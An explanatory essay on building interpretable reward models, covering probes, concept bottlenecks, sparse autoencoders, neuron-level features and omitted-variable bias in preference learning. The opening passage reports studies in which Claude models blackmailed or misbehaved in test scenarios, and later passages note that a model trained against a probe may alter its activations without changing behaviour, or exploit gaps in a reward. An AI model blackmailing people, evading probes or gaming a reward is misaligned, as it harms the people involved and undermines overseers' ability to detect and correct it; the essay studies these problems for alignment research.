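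The advice examples are the most interesting because they look so different from the tests. The user has the dilemma, and the AI only talks about it. The model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment than the models trained on test-like dilemmas, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, trained on test-like dilemmas and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on such dilemmas.

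As one step in preparing the advice examples, Claude reread each conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The rewriting could have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of reasons. The comparison between 15% and 3% comes closer to doing so, since the AI behaved well in both sets of examples, but the extra instructions may also have changed other things about the responses.

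In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents discussing the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories were not about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In related experiments on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Models with better recall of the constitution also tended to behave better, which is some evidence that they had not merely memorised it.

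The lessons seemed to remain partly tied to the character of Claude. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models also answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. The training may therefore have less effect in situations unlike the tests. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out harmful actions their tests would miss.

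### Whose concepts do the reasons use?

An assistant that knows the reason for a rule can apply it to cases the wording doesn't cover. Suppose a rule forbids an assistant from telling relatives about a patient's diagnosis. The patient then asks the assistant to manage the family's shared calendar, and it has to decide whether to enter an appointment at a cancer clinic. The rule doesn't mention appointments. But if the assistant knows the rule exists so that patients can decide who learns about their health, it has reason to ask her before adding the appointment.

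Explaining reasons loosens the fixed vocabulary in the sense that the drafters don't need to anticipate calendars, and the model can use any distinction it can represent. McDowell's argument about cruelty gives this approach some support, since it implies that explaining the point of a concept should work better than adding clauses to its definition.

But the model's own concepts now determine the distinctions, instead of the document, and those concepts came mostly from its training text. The assistant needs an idea of what it means for the patient to decide who knows. If it assumes that anyone who shares a calendar has agreed to share everything on it, it will enter the appointment and conclude that doing so is consistent with the reason it was given. Longer explanations can narrow the range of interpretations, but the model has to interpret those explanations too.

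Moving from a list to a constitution is probably worthwhile for capable models, whose concepts cover far more than any list could, but it makes errors harder to find. A reader can see that a list doesn't mention appointments, but can't tell from a constitution how a model understands consent. Good results on blackmail and sabotage provide limited reassurance, because ordinary text often includes explanations of why both are wrong. A harder test would use concepts that people and models are likely to understand differently, and check whether the constitution's explanation of them brings the model's judgements closer to people's in cases it doesn't mention.

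## Concepts read from a network's activations

Researchers can look inside a model for its concept of "consent", which a constitution doesn't show. As a network processes a text, each layer computes a list of numbers called activations. If some combination of these numbers tracks whether a patient has agreed to something, a developer can use it as a feature in a reward function. The network has already learned to recognise the concept, so the developer only has to find it and name it correctly. The name is harder to check, because a reward function built on wrongly named concepts can still predict people's preferences well.

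### Three ways to obtain a concept

A *probe* starts from a concept that somebody has chosen. To build one for honesty, a researcher collects honest and dishonest statements, runs them through the network and records the activations h at one layer. She then fits a small classifier, usually a linear one:

score = σ(v · h + b)

Training finds the direction v and the offset b that best separate the two sets of statements, and leaves the network unchanged. The researcher names the concept, but her examples determine what the probe detects. If every dishonest statement in her set is also false, and every honest one is true, a probe for falsehood will separate the sets perfectly. It will mark honest mistakes as dishonest and miss true statements chosen to mislead. If developers train a model against a probe, the model may learn to change its activations without changing its behaviour.

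In a *concept bottleneck model*, an encoder turns each input x into scores c for a list of named concepts, and a predictor produces the answer y from those scores alone. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers, gives the example of a model that is given a photo of a living room and wrongly scores "bed" at 0.8. A user can set that score to zero and get a new prediction without retraining the model. The designer chooses the concepts on the list, and the encoder usually learns to detect them from labelled examples. The survey treats choosing concepts and detecting them as separate problems. A bad list causes missing features and merged distinctions, while bad detection causes mismeasured features.

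A sparse autoencoder finds features first and gets names for them afterwards. One common version computes

z = TopK(W(h − b)), ĥ = Dz + b

Here W and D are matrices, and z is a list of feature strengths, often many times longer than h. TopK keeps the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts W and D to make the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible, without using labels. A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a short description of it. A distinction that matters a great deal to people may get no feature if it contributes little to the reconstruction.

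| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What fixes the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with labelled examples of one concept | A score for that concept | The researcher's choice of concept and examples |
| Concept bottleneck | Inputs, concept labels and correct answers | A score for each concept, and an answer based only on the scores | The designer's list |
| Sparse autoencoder | Unlabelled activations | Thousands of features | The training data and objective, with names added later |

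### Leakage

A concept bottleneck assumes that the input x gives no further information about the answer y once the concept scores c are known (y ⊥ x | c). This assumption fails if the list of concepts is incomplete. Knab and colleagues explain that the remaining information is then either lost at the bottleneck or leaks through it. *Leakage* occurs when a concept's score carries extra information that the predictor uses. A score for "polite" has ample room for this because it is a number with many decimal places, while the concept needs only a yes or a no.

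Suppose people who compare a chatbot's answers care only about accuracy, but the designer's list contains only "polite" and "respectful". In the training data, every polite answer is also respectful. Training could arrive at these scores:

| Response | "Polite" score | "Respectful" score | Reward = 10 × polite − 10 × respectful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite and accurate | 0.9 | 0.8 | +1 |
| Polite and inaccurate | 0.8 | 0.9 | −1 |
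| Rude and accurate | 0.2 | 0.1 | +1 |
| Rude and inaccurate | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 |

If a score above 0.5 counts as a yes, both concepts classify every response correctly. The reward ranks every accurate response above every inaccurate one, so it predicts people's choices perfectly. But someone who read the weights would conclude that people love politeness and hate respect, when they care about neither.

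Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 would expose the problem, because every reward would become zero and the model would do no better than chance. A developer might also notice it when correcting a score by hand. For example, she might raise the "polite" score of the polite but inaccurate response from 0.8 to 1, since the response is clearly polite. Its reward would then rise from −1 to +1, the same as for an accurate response. Correcting concepts by hand is supposed to be one of the main advantages of a bottleneck, but here it makes the reward less accurate.

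Leakage can make up for a concept missing from the list. Here it lets the reward take accuracy into account, which a strict bottleneck with the same list would have to ignore. But the developer can't see that accuracy affects the reward or adjust how much it counts. If the raters had rewarded flattery instead, flattery could have entered the reward in the same way.

The risk depends on how the designer trains the encoder and the predictor. If they are trained together, errors in the final answer change the concept scores, so training can create a leak like the one in the table. If the encoder is trained first and then fixed, the only extra information the predictor can use is what the scores already contain. The safest option is to train the predictor on the true labels, which are all 0 or 1 and so have no decimals that could carry extra information. However, the predictor is then not trained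 on the encoder's mistakes.

Wrong concept labels are easier to notice because they tend to reduce accuracy. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that wrong labels lowered performance by 25% in some cases. Even a correct label can become wrong during training, because developers often crop images at random and a crop may remove the tail from a picture labelled "has tail". The paper's method trains the model to prefer the labelled set of concepts to its own prediction, and changes nothing if the two agree. Its updates are smaller on average than the standard ones, so a wrong label does less damage. The method did better than standard training on three datasets, with and without added errors.

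### A reward model with ten named concepts

*Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses a concept bottleneck as a reward model, called CB-RM. An existing language model turns the prompt and response into embeddings. Smaller networks use these embeddings to compute ten concept scores and a weight for each score. As in ArmoRM, the weights depend on the prompt.

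The concepts include helpfulness, correctness, honesty, safety and verbosity. GPT-4o produced the labels by choosing which of two responses was better on each concept, so its choices define what "honesty" means in this model.

Labelling ten concepts for every pair of responses is expensive, so Laguna and colleagues chose the labels they estimated would most reduce the model's uncertainty. Concept accuracy rose faster with this method than with random choice. A simpler rule, picking the concepts with the most uncertain scores, made little difference.

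The methods predicted which response people would prefer about equally well, even though some produced better concept scores. Leakage could explain this, since CB-RM learns its concepts and its reward together. Alternatively, the ten concepts may be so closely related that a rough sense of overall quality is enough to predict preferences. In either case, accuracy on preferences is weak evidence that the score called "honesty" measures honesty.

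A further experiment used embeddings from language models whose original training data probably included the same preference dataset. The concepts were already strongly correlated in those embeddings, and concept labels did not improve performance. An existing network may therefore not be a neutral source of concepts, because it may have already learned from the preference data.

### Rewards built on sparse features

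*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents SARM, a reward model that gets its concepts from a language model's activations instead of a written list. A sparse autoencoder's encoder converts the activations halfway through the language model into feature strengths. SARM multiplies each strength by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the reward.

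The researchers first trained the autoencoder on about a billion tokens of ordinary text, using only the last token of each sentence because they wanted features that describe whole sentences. They then froze the encoder, discarded the language model's later layers, and used 80,000 comparisons to train the remaining layers and the weights. The largest version has about 65,000 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one response.

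This version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. The best competitor tested scored 72.5, and ArmoRM scored 66.5. Replacing the encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size lowered the score to 68.4. The learned dictionary therefore helps, but a model without one still did better than ArmoRM, so most of the accuracy doesn't depend on meaningful features.

The claim that SARM is interpretable rests mostly on GPT-4o's descriptions of its features. Some descriptions fit well, such as that of a feature linked to harmful actions and advice, which has a negative weight and responds to text about credit card theft and deleting evidence. Others are doubtful. A feature that GPT-4o associated with ethical considerations has a positive weight, but its examples include a closing line that invites further questions. Another, supposedly for derogatory and offensive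 text, responds to a mild joke about tourists in a bar and to advice about living frugally under an alias. If these examples are typical, SARM gives higher rewards for polite endings through a feature labeled as ethical.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature's weight has the intended effect. They found the feature most closely associated with safe responses in one dataset and multiplied its weight by a constant. On a different dataset, rewards rose for good responses to safety prompts and hardly changed for anything else. This is better evidence than a description of the feature, because it shows that the feature picks out roughly the right responses in new data. But the test covered only one feature, chosen because it had the strongest association with safe responses.

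The features may also change meaning during training. The encoder is frozen, but the layers beneath it continue to learn from the comparisons, and nothing in that training requires a feature to stand for a single concept. Training could therefore push any useful information into any feature, as in a leaking bottleneck. GPT-4o describes the features after this training, so its descriptions are at least up to date. The paper acknowledges that an autoencoder's features may not match the concepts people want.

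*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) leaves the language model unchanged. It finds the autoencoder features that are active more often in preferred responses and those that are active more often in rejected ones, and keeps the top 128 of each kind. Each feature has a direction in activation space. SparseRM takes the dot product of a response's activations with each of the 256 directions, and a small network computes a reward from the results.

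Liu and colleagues compared this with other inputs to the same kind of network. These are the percentages of preferences that each version predicted correctly on three datasets:

| Input to the reward | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengths of the sparse features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Dot products with random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Dot products with the chosen directions | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
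| All the activations | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

The chosen directions are only 1.4 to 2.9 percentage points better than random ones. A random direction has no meaning, so an accuracy of 93% doesn't show that a reward model is using the concepts its features are supposed to represent. Random directions work because each dot product combines information from across the activations, and a small network can recover much of that information from many dot products.

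Dot products with meaningful directions also mix concepts. Suppose a response's activations consist of one unit along an "honesty" direction and two along a "confidence" direction, and the dot product of the two directions is 0.3. The honesty reading is then 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6, and more than a third of it comes from confidence. The strengths of the sparse features are meant to separate concepts, yet they predicted preferences less well than the dot products on all three datasets. Liu and colleagues attribute this to each response having few non-zero strengths. The extra information in the dot products could also have been useful for predicting preferences.

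The SparseRM paper argues that the chosen directions hold up better on new kinds of text. In one test, the reward model filtered the data for further training of a language model. On SafeRLHF, the resulting model preferred the safer response 79.9% of the time with SparseRM as the filter and 78.7% with a reward model that used all the activations. The other two datasets showed smaller differences in the same direction. With 1,000 test comparisons, 1.2 points is about one standard error, so this is weak evidence. A stronger test would include 256 random directions, because any set of 256 readings discards most of the activations, and that alone might make a reward model more robust.

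### What compression removes

An *information bottleneck*, which has no named concepts, penalizes the reward model during training for each bit of information that its internal representation keeps about the input. The hope is that irrelevant features, such as length, will disappear first because they contribute least to predicting preferences.

Liu and Shukla tested this on reward models for safety in *Compression at a Cost*. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations just before and just after the bottleneck, then checked which features survived. The features they classed as spurious disappeared, but features relevant to safety also became weaker. The best compressed model scored lower on average on RewardBench than an ordinary reward model. They describe the compressed models as highly specialised safety judges, so a weaker feature didn't necessarily make a model bad at judging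 safety. Also, because the two autoencoders learn separate dictionaries of features, a feature could seem to vanish because the second dictionary failed to find it.

Ordinary training can unintentionally push a reward model's activations for different kinds of responses closer together. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes fine-tuning reward models on narrow sets of preferences. In one model, the angle between the activations for sound and harmful responses shrank from 27.6° to 3.5° at the last token, the only token the reward uses. If the activations keep the same length, the largest gap in reward that a given set of weights can produce falls by a factor of about eight. The angles shrank whether the training favoured harmful responses or merely polite ones, so using harmless training data doesn't prevent this compression.

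When the researchers averaged the activations over all tokens, the angle shrank by at most 8.5°. So a probe on those averages might still distinguish sound responses from harmful ones, even though the reward could barely separate them. Finding a concept in a reward model's activations doesn't show that the model's reward depends on that concept.

### Does a feature respond whenever it should?

Researchers usually name a sparse feature by looking at texts that activate it. This can show that a feature for insults responds only to insults, but it can't show how many insults it misses. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably features respond to the texts they should. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 texts that activated the feature and asked for ten similar ones. A feature's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts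 that activate it.

Of 1,347 features that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, most responded to more than half of the new texts, but 82 did not, and 23 of those responded to at most a fifth. Differences between the new texts and the originals don't seem to explain the misses. People who compared 62 of the missed texts with the originals rated 79% of them indistinguishable, compared with 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

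The true proportion of insensitive features may be higher, because the researchers had to exclude nearly 80% of the features they sampled. Some responded too rarely to test, and others did not respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries. One known cause of low sensitivity is *absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may not respond to algebra because the dictionary has a separate feature for algebra, and using both would be less sparse.

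A designer couldn't easily detect this from the learned weights. Suppose 20% of responses contain an insult, each insult reduces a response's value by 4, and the feature responds to half of the insults and nothing else. Least squares gives the feature a weight of −3.56, close to the true value of −4. Random noise would shrink the weight much more. Yet half of the insults receive no penalty, and a model trained on this reward can learn which ones.

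### Would another dictionary contain the same features?

If a second autoencoder found different features in the same network, it would be hard to treat either set as the network's own concepts. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. They paired the features and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was above 0.7 both between the directions used to detect the features and between those used to reconstruct the activations. That threshold allows directions to be up to about 45° apart, though unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would usually be close to 90° apart.

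| Training tokens | Shared features, BatchTopK autoencoder | Shared features, ReLU autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 50 million tokens, both kinds of autoencoder reconstructed the activations almost as well as the full versions, yet fewer than half of their features matched. Some of the weaker pairs had little in common. For example, the closest counterpart to a feature for words about cancer and medical research was a feature for mathematical expressions and code. A good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that a particular feature would appear again.

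The paper also summarises earlier studies of dictionaries that differed only in their random starting point. Paulo and Belrose found that such dictionaries learn substantially different features. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces the features cover are nevertheless similar, even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and fall into groups that do recur. The dictionaries may therefore cover a similar space but divide it into different features.

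The choice of dictionary matters more for interpreting a reward than for computing it. Suppose one dictionary has features a and b, and the reward is 3a + b. If another dictionary instead has features u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2, the same reward is about 2.83u + 1.41v. Both versions give every response the same score, but they put different weights on features with different descriptions. Reducing the weight on u would change the reward in a way that changing a single weight in the first version could not reproduce.

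### Neurons instead of learned features

Another option is to use the network's own neurons, the individual units inside its layers. Everyone who studies a given network then works with the same units, rather than with different dictionaries that may disagree. Researchers had largely given up on this because many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that networks have more concepts to represent than neurons, so they use the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

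*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that this was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and helped find the original examples, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs. Neurons often appear to mix concepts because they come to detect things associated with what they already detect. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape common to both.

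Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on the cutoff below which activations are ignored. Other work supports parts of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, that short descriptions of neurons can predict how they behave. In the model they tested for sparsity, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons raised the prediction loss by 2.9%.

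*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, published by Anthropic) examines what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model is active both for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, since the software is called John the Ripper, which explains a mixture that otherwise looks arbitrary. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John. In the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These findings suggest that descriptions based only on activating texts, like those for SARM, can miss what a unit does.

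The sceptics mostly object to how far these results go. Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Hilton could be right even if every neuron has a simple description, because knowing what each neuron does doesn't explain how thousands of them combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports measurements from 23 open models. When loss is allowed to rise by at most 2.9%, the largest Gemma 3 model needs 21.5% of its neurons for each token, compared with 37.9% for the smallest. That is still about 20 times as many neurons, so a full explanation of one prediction gets longer as models grow.

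A further objection is that a neuron may have one clear function on the ordinary text that researchers use and do something else on the unusual inputs that a policy finds while maximising a reward. This matters because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations nobody expected, as testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*.

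Neurons are also less accurate than probes at some of the tasks a reward model would need to do. In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), neurons chosen without labels detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The classifiers could do better because they represent harm more accurately or because they rely on patterns specific to the labelled data, and accuracy on text similar to that data can't show which explanation is right.

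The two sides may also be describing different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that superposition is unlikely in the neurons but likely in the *residual stream*, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. Reward models normally take their input from the residual stream, and so do SARM and SparseRM. If Linsefors is right, a network could have clear neurons and still give its reward model an input in which many concepts overlap. To benefit from clear neurons, a designer would have to build the reward on the neurons' activations, probably from many layers, and then learn a weight for each of a very large number of neurons.

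## Why tests of the learned values miss errors in the representation

Developers usually judge a reward by its *held-out accuracy*, whether it rests on neurons, probes or a written list. This is how well it predicts judgements from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. A reward with a serious first-stage error can pass this test. If it scores poorly, the developer may blame inconsistent annotators and leave the features unchanged.

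### A missing feature can look like carelessness

The clearest case uses a *probit* model of choice, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose a person compares two options whose feature readings differ by Δφ. She picks the first option if

w · Δφ + ε > 0

where ε is a random slip, drawn afresh for each judgement from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The chance that she picks the first option is Φ(w · Δφ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

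Now suppose she also cares about something that has no feature. It adds an amount u to each comparison, where u is independent of the recorded features and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². She picks the first option if w · Δφ + u + ε > 0. The learner observes neither u nor ε, and their sum is also normal, with variance 1 + τ². Dividing by the standard deviation gives

P(first option) = Φ(w · Δφ / √(1 + τ²))

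A probit model without the missing feature therefore fits the data perfectly, with every weight divided by √(1 + τ²). If τ² = 3, every weight halves. When the recorded features favour an option by one unit and the options are equal on the missing feature, she picks it 84% of the time, but the learned model predicts 69%. That prediction exactly matches how often she picks it across many pairs with the same one-unit gap, because the missing feature sometimes favours the other option.

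An annotator who has no hidden concern, but whose slips have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, would produce the same percentages for every pair. If the annotator judges each pair only once, no amount of data can distinguish the two explanations.

The usual checks do not reveal the error. The ratios between the weights are correct, so someone who cares twice as much about the laptop as about the table still appears to. The predicted probabilities are also correct on average. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (Cramer, 2005) reports the same pattern in simulations of logit models, the family that includes Bradley–Terry. Leaving out a variable unrelated to the others pushed their weights towards zero but did not bias the estimated effect of each remaining variable on the outcome.

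In *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, Matthews and Badi (2014) derive the exact result for probit models and a close approximation for logit models. In the approximation, the weights shrink by a factor of √(1 + 0.346σ²), where σ² is the variance that the omitted variables contribute. They study medical trials, where the estimated benefit of a treatment can shrink in this way no matter how many patients take part. In simulations with two million observations and σ² = 12, a true weight of 0.5 fell to 0.206 and a true weight of 1.5 fell to 0.619. Both fell to about 41% of their true values, so the ratio between them barely changed.

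*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on modelling social networks, reports that when a choice has more than two options, an omission still tends to shrink the remaining weights but also shifts probability between the alternatives in complicated ways.

The harm comes from omitting u, because training on this reward gives the policy no incentive to protect whatever u measures. The shrinkage itself may do little harm. Under the KL penalty described earlier, halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty, which developers adjust anyway.

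Cleaning the data can make this worse. Suppose two annotators are equally careful, but only the second cares about the missing feature. On pairs with a one-unit gap, the first picks the favoured option 84% of the time and the second 69%. A developer who discards the second annotator for being less predictable would lose the answers that contain the evidence of the error.

### Test data repeat the training correlations

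If the missing feature is correlated with a recorded one, the ratios go wrong as well. In the earlier example, the true value was 2a + 3b, the learner had no feature for b, and least squares gave a a weight of 3.5. In a Bradley–Terry model, that weight also shrinks. If the differences in a and b each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, Matthews and Badi's approximation gives

3.5 / √(1 + 0.346 × 9 × 0.75) ≈ 1.92

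which is almost the true weight of 2. The two errors nearly cancel, so a designer who somehow knew the true weight on a would find the result reassuring. But a third feature that also has a true weight of 2, and is unrelated to b, would receive only 1.10. People would seem to care 1.75 times as much about a as about the third feature, when they care about both equally.

Held-out data cannot reveal this because a and b are correlated there too. The coffee robot wrongly inferred that people wanted to protect the laptop. Such a test would not have caught the mistake, because more paths like the ones that led to this inference would have supported the same conclusion.

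### Evaluators overlook what a list leaves out

Evaluators who use the same criteria as the training signal will miss whatever those criteria leave out. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges preferred the trained medical model when they used its training rubric and the untrained one when they did not. Research on human decisions suggests that even careful readers of a rubric would find it hard to notice what it lacks.

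Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment they had published in 1978. They showed college students a *fault tree*, a branching chart of the reasons a car might fail to start. For every 100 delayed trips, the students estimated how many each branch would cause. One group saw six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw charts with three of the six branches removed, and instructions warning that the categories probably did not cover everything. These are the average estimates for the full chart and one of the shortened ones:

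| Cause | Full chart (93 students) | Shortened chart (29 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26% | 43% |
| Fuel system | 19% | 31% |
| Engine | 8% | 12% |
| Starting system, ignition and mischief | 39% | Not shown |
| All other problems | 8% | 14% |

If the students had allowed for the missing branches, they would have raised "all other problems" to about 47%. They gave most of the missing branches' probability to the causes still on the chart, much as the weight on a missing feature can move to a recorded one. The result was similar for the other shortened chart, where the students' estimate for other problems was 23%, when allowing for the missing branches would have made it 61%.

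Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience did only somewhat better than the students. On the first shortened chart, they assigned 22% to other problems, while the estimates of mechanics who saw the full chart implied 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing probability to the right place and the students moved about a sixth. However, the groups of mechanics were small. In a follow-up study, people who saw a shortened chart also judged starting failures less likely overall.

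Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations: that the missing causes don't come to mind, that the categories are ambiguous, and that people find the chart credible. The last is especially relevant to readable rewards. Suppose a developer publishes weights of 45% for accuracy, 30% for clarity and 25% for tone. The weights add up to 100% with no line for anything else, so the list looks even more complete than the charts did. The labels may also be wrong, since leakage can give a sensible-looking score a meaning its label doesn't suggest. The fault-tree experiments didn't involve reward models, but there is little reason to expect developers to notice omissions better than mechanics do.

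### People forget their own objectives

Asking people directly what matters to them doesn't reliably fill the gaps. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked business students to list their objectives for an important decision. The students then ticked the objectives that mattered to them on a master list of about 30 possible ones and matched these to their own lists. The first two studies asked about choosing a business school, which the participants had recently done. In the second study, they ranked their objectives about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. The third study asked students who were choosing a summer internship at the time, and gave them a week to think, with a reminder halfway through.

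| | Business school | Business school, ranked a week later | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Relevant objectives they had listed | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Relevant objectives they had missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Missed their most important objective | 10% | 35% | – |
| Missed at least one of their top five | 71% | 79% | – |

The missed objectives mattered to participants. In the internship study, participants rated them 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. They gave only 2.9 to a made-up objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, so they weren't just approving everything they read.

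The results were similar at Seagate Software, where one of the researchers interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them by topic and let them revise their answers. The executives named an average of 14 of the 39 objectives the group produced, and only one named more than half. They then agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted.

Bond and colleagues conclude that models of choice based only on the objectives people report will often suffer from omitted-variable bias, but they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the omissions led to worse decisions. A master list of objectives may also create some of the concerns it seems to uncover, since people can sincerely call something important without having acted on it. But if a forgotten objective did influence someone's choices, learning a reward from those choices would attribute its effect to noise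 or to another feature.

### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

A learner can also check for itself whether its features explain what people do. In their 2020 coffee-robot study, Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate how rational the person appeared to be, as well as what she wanted. For a demonstrated path ξ, they used

P(ξ | w, β) ∝ exp(β w · φ(ξ))

β is the person's apparent rationality. When β is zero, she chooses paths at random, and when it is high, she almost always chooses the best one. Many methods fix β in advance, but this robot kept a probability for every combination of w and β. The length of w has to be fixed, because doubling w and halving β would leave every prediction unchanged. The halved weights in the probit example would therefore appear here as a halved β.

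Bobu and colleagues call β the robot's *situational confidence*. If the most likely β is low for every possible w, none of the robot's hypotheses explains the person's behaviour well. The robot can then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input and continue as before.

They tested this with 12 people, 19 possible sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100:

| Instruction | Did the robot have the feature? | Result |
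|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | High confidence in the right weights from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
| Keep the cup away from your body | No | Low confidence in every set of weights |
| The same, from another starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence in protecting the laptop, others low confidence in everything |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes, but mismeasured | Unclear from one demonstration, but the right weights from all 12 together |

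The method worked in the second case, where no other feature was correlated with the missing one, but the third case shows how it can fail when one is. Confidence can also fall when the features are correct. In the first case, a good demonstration gave a most likely β of about 100, but all 12 together gave about 1, because two participants had brought the cup too close to the laptop. Bobu and colleagues suggest using simulated demonstrations to decide how low β must be before the robot treats it as a warning.

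They also adapted the method to physical corrections, where the robot has to respond almost immediately. It estimates β from the wasted effort in a push:

β = k / (2λ(‖p‖² − ‖p*‖²))

Here p is the person's push, p* is the gentlest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount, k is the number of dimensions of a push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose someone twists the arm to hold the cup upright while lowering it slightly. If the robot's only feature is height, a gentle downward push would have changed that feature by the same amount. The estimated β is therefore low, and the robot changes its weights very little.

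In a user study, 12 people corrected a robot that carried a cup too high or at the wrong angle. The robot had the relevant feature on some tasks but not on others. When the feature was missing, estimating β led to significantly lower regret than assuming that every push made sense, but the two methods performed about equally well when the robot had the feature. Participants also reported less unintended learning when the robot estimated β. They did not find it significantly better at understanding what they wanted or at completing the task, which is unsurprising because ignoring a confusing push doesn't teach the robot what the push meant.

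Bobu and colleagues admit that a robot can mistake misspecification for slight noise. This is more likely when it has many hypotheses, because one of them may fit the data by accident. In the probit example, the missing feature only halves β, a smaller change than the roughly threefold gap between neighbouring values of β in their experiment. They add that the method cannot distinguish wrong features from a wrong assumption about how people choose.

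### Asking the same question twice

A low β would be easier to interpret if the developer knew how careless the person really was. The developer could find out by asking her to judge the same pair again, since her slips will vary from one judgment to the next, while any feature of the pair that the representation lacks will stay the same.

Consider pairs that the learned reward scores as ties. If the annotator is merely careless, her two answers will agree 50% of the time. If she has the missing concern from the probit example, with τ² = 3, the correlation between u + ε on the two occasions is 3/4, and her answers will agree with probability

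½ + arcsin(0.75) / π ≈ 77%

Repeated questions can therefore help distinguish between two explanations that single judgements cannot. They also help to reveal noisy feature readings, since the person responds to the same real difference both times, whatever the sensor recorded. But she might remember her first answer, or always favour whichever option comes first, so the developer should leave time between the questions and reverse the order of the options. The test cannot detect a missing feature that always varies with a recorded one, because the learned reward then predicts her answers well.

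### Comparing the reward with a more flexible model

Another approach is to train a flexible model, such as a large neural network, on the same judgements, using the full input instead of the feature list. If it predicts new judgements noticeably better than the learned reward does, the features have probably lost something that affected people's choices. For the tied pairs above, a model that could measure u exactly would predict 83% of the answers, compared with 50% for the learned reward.

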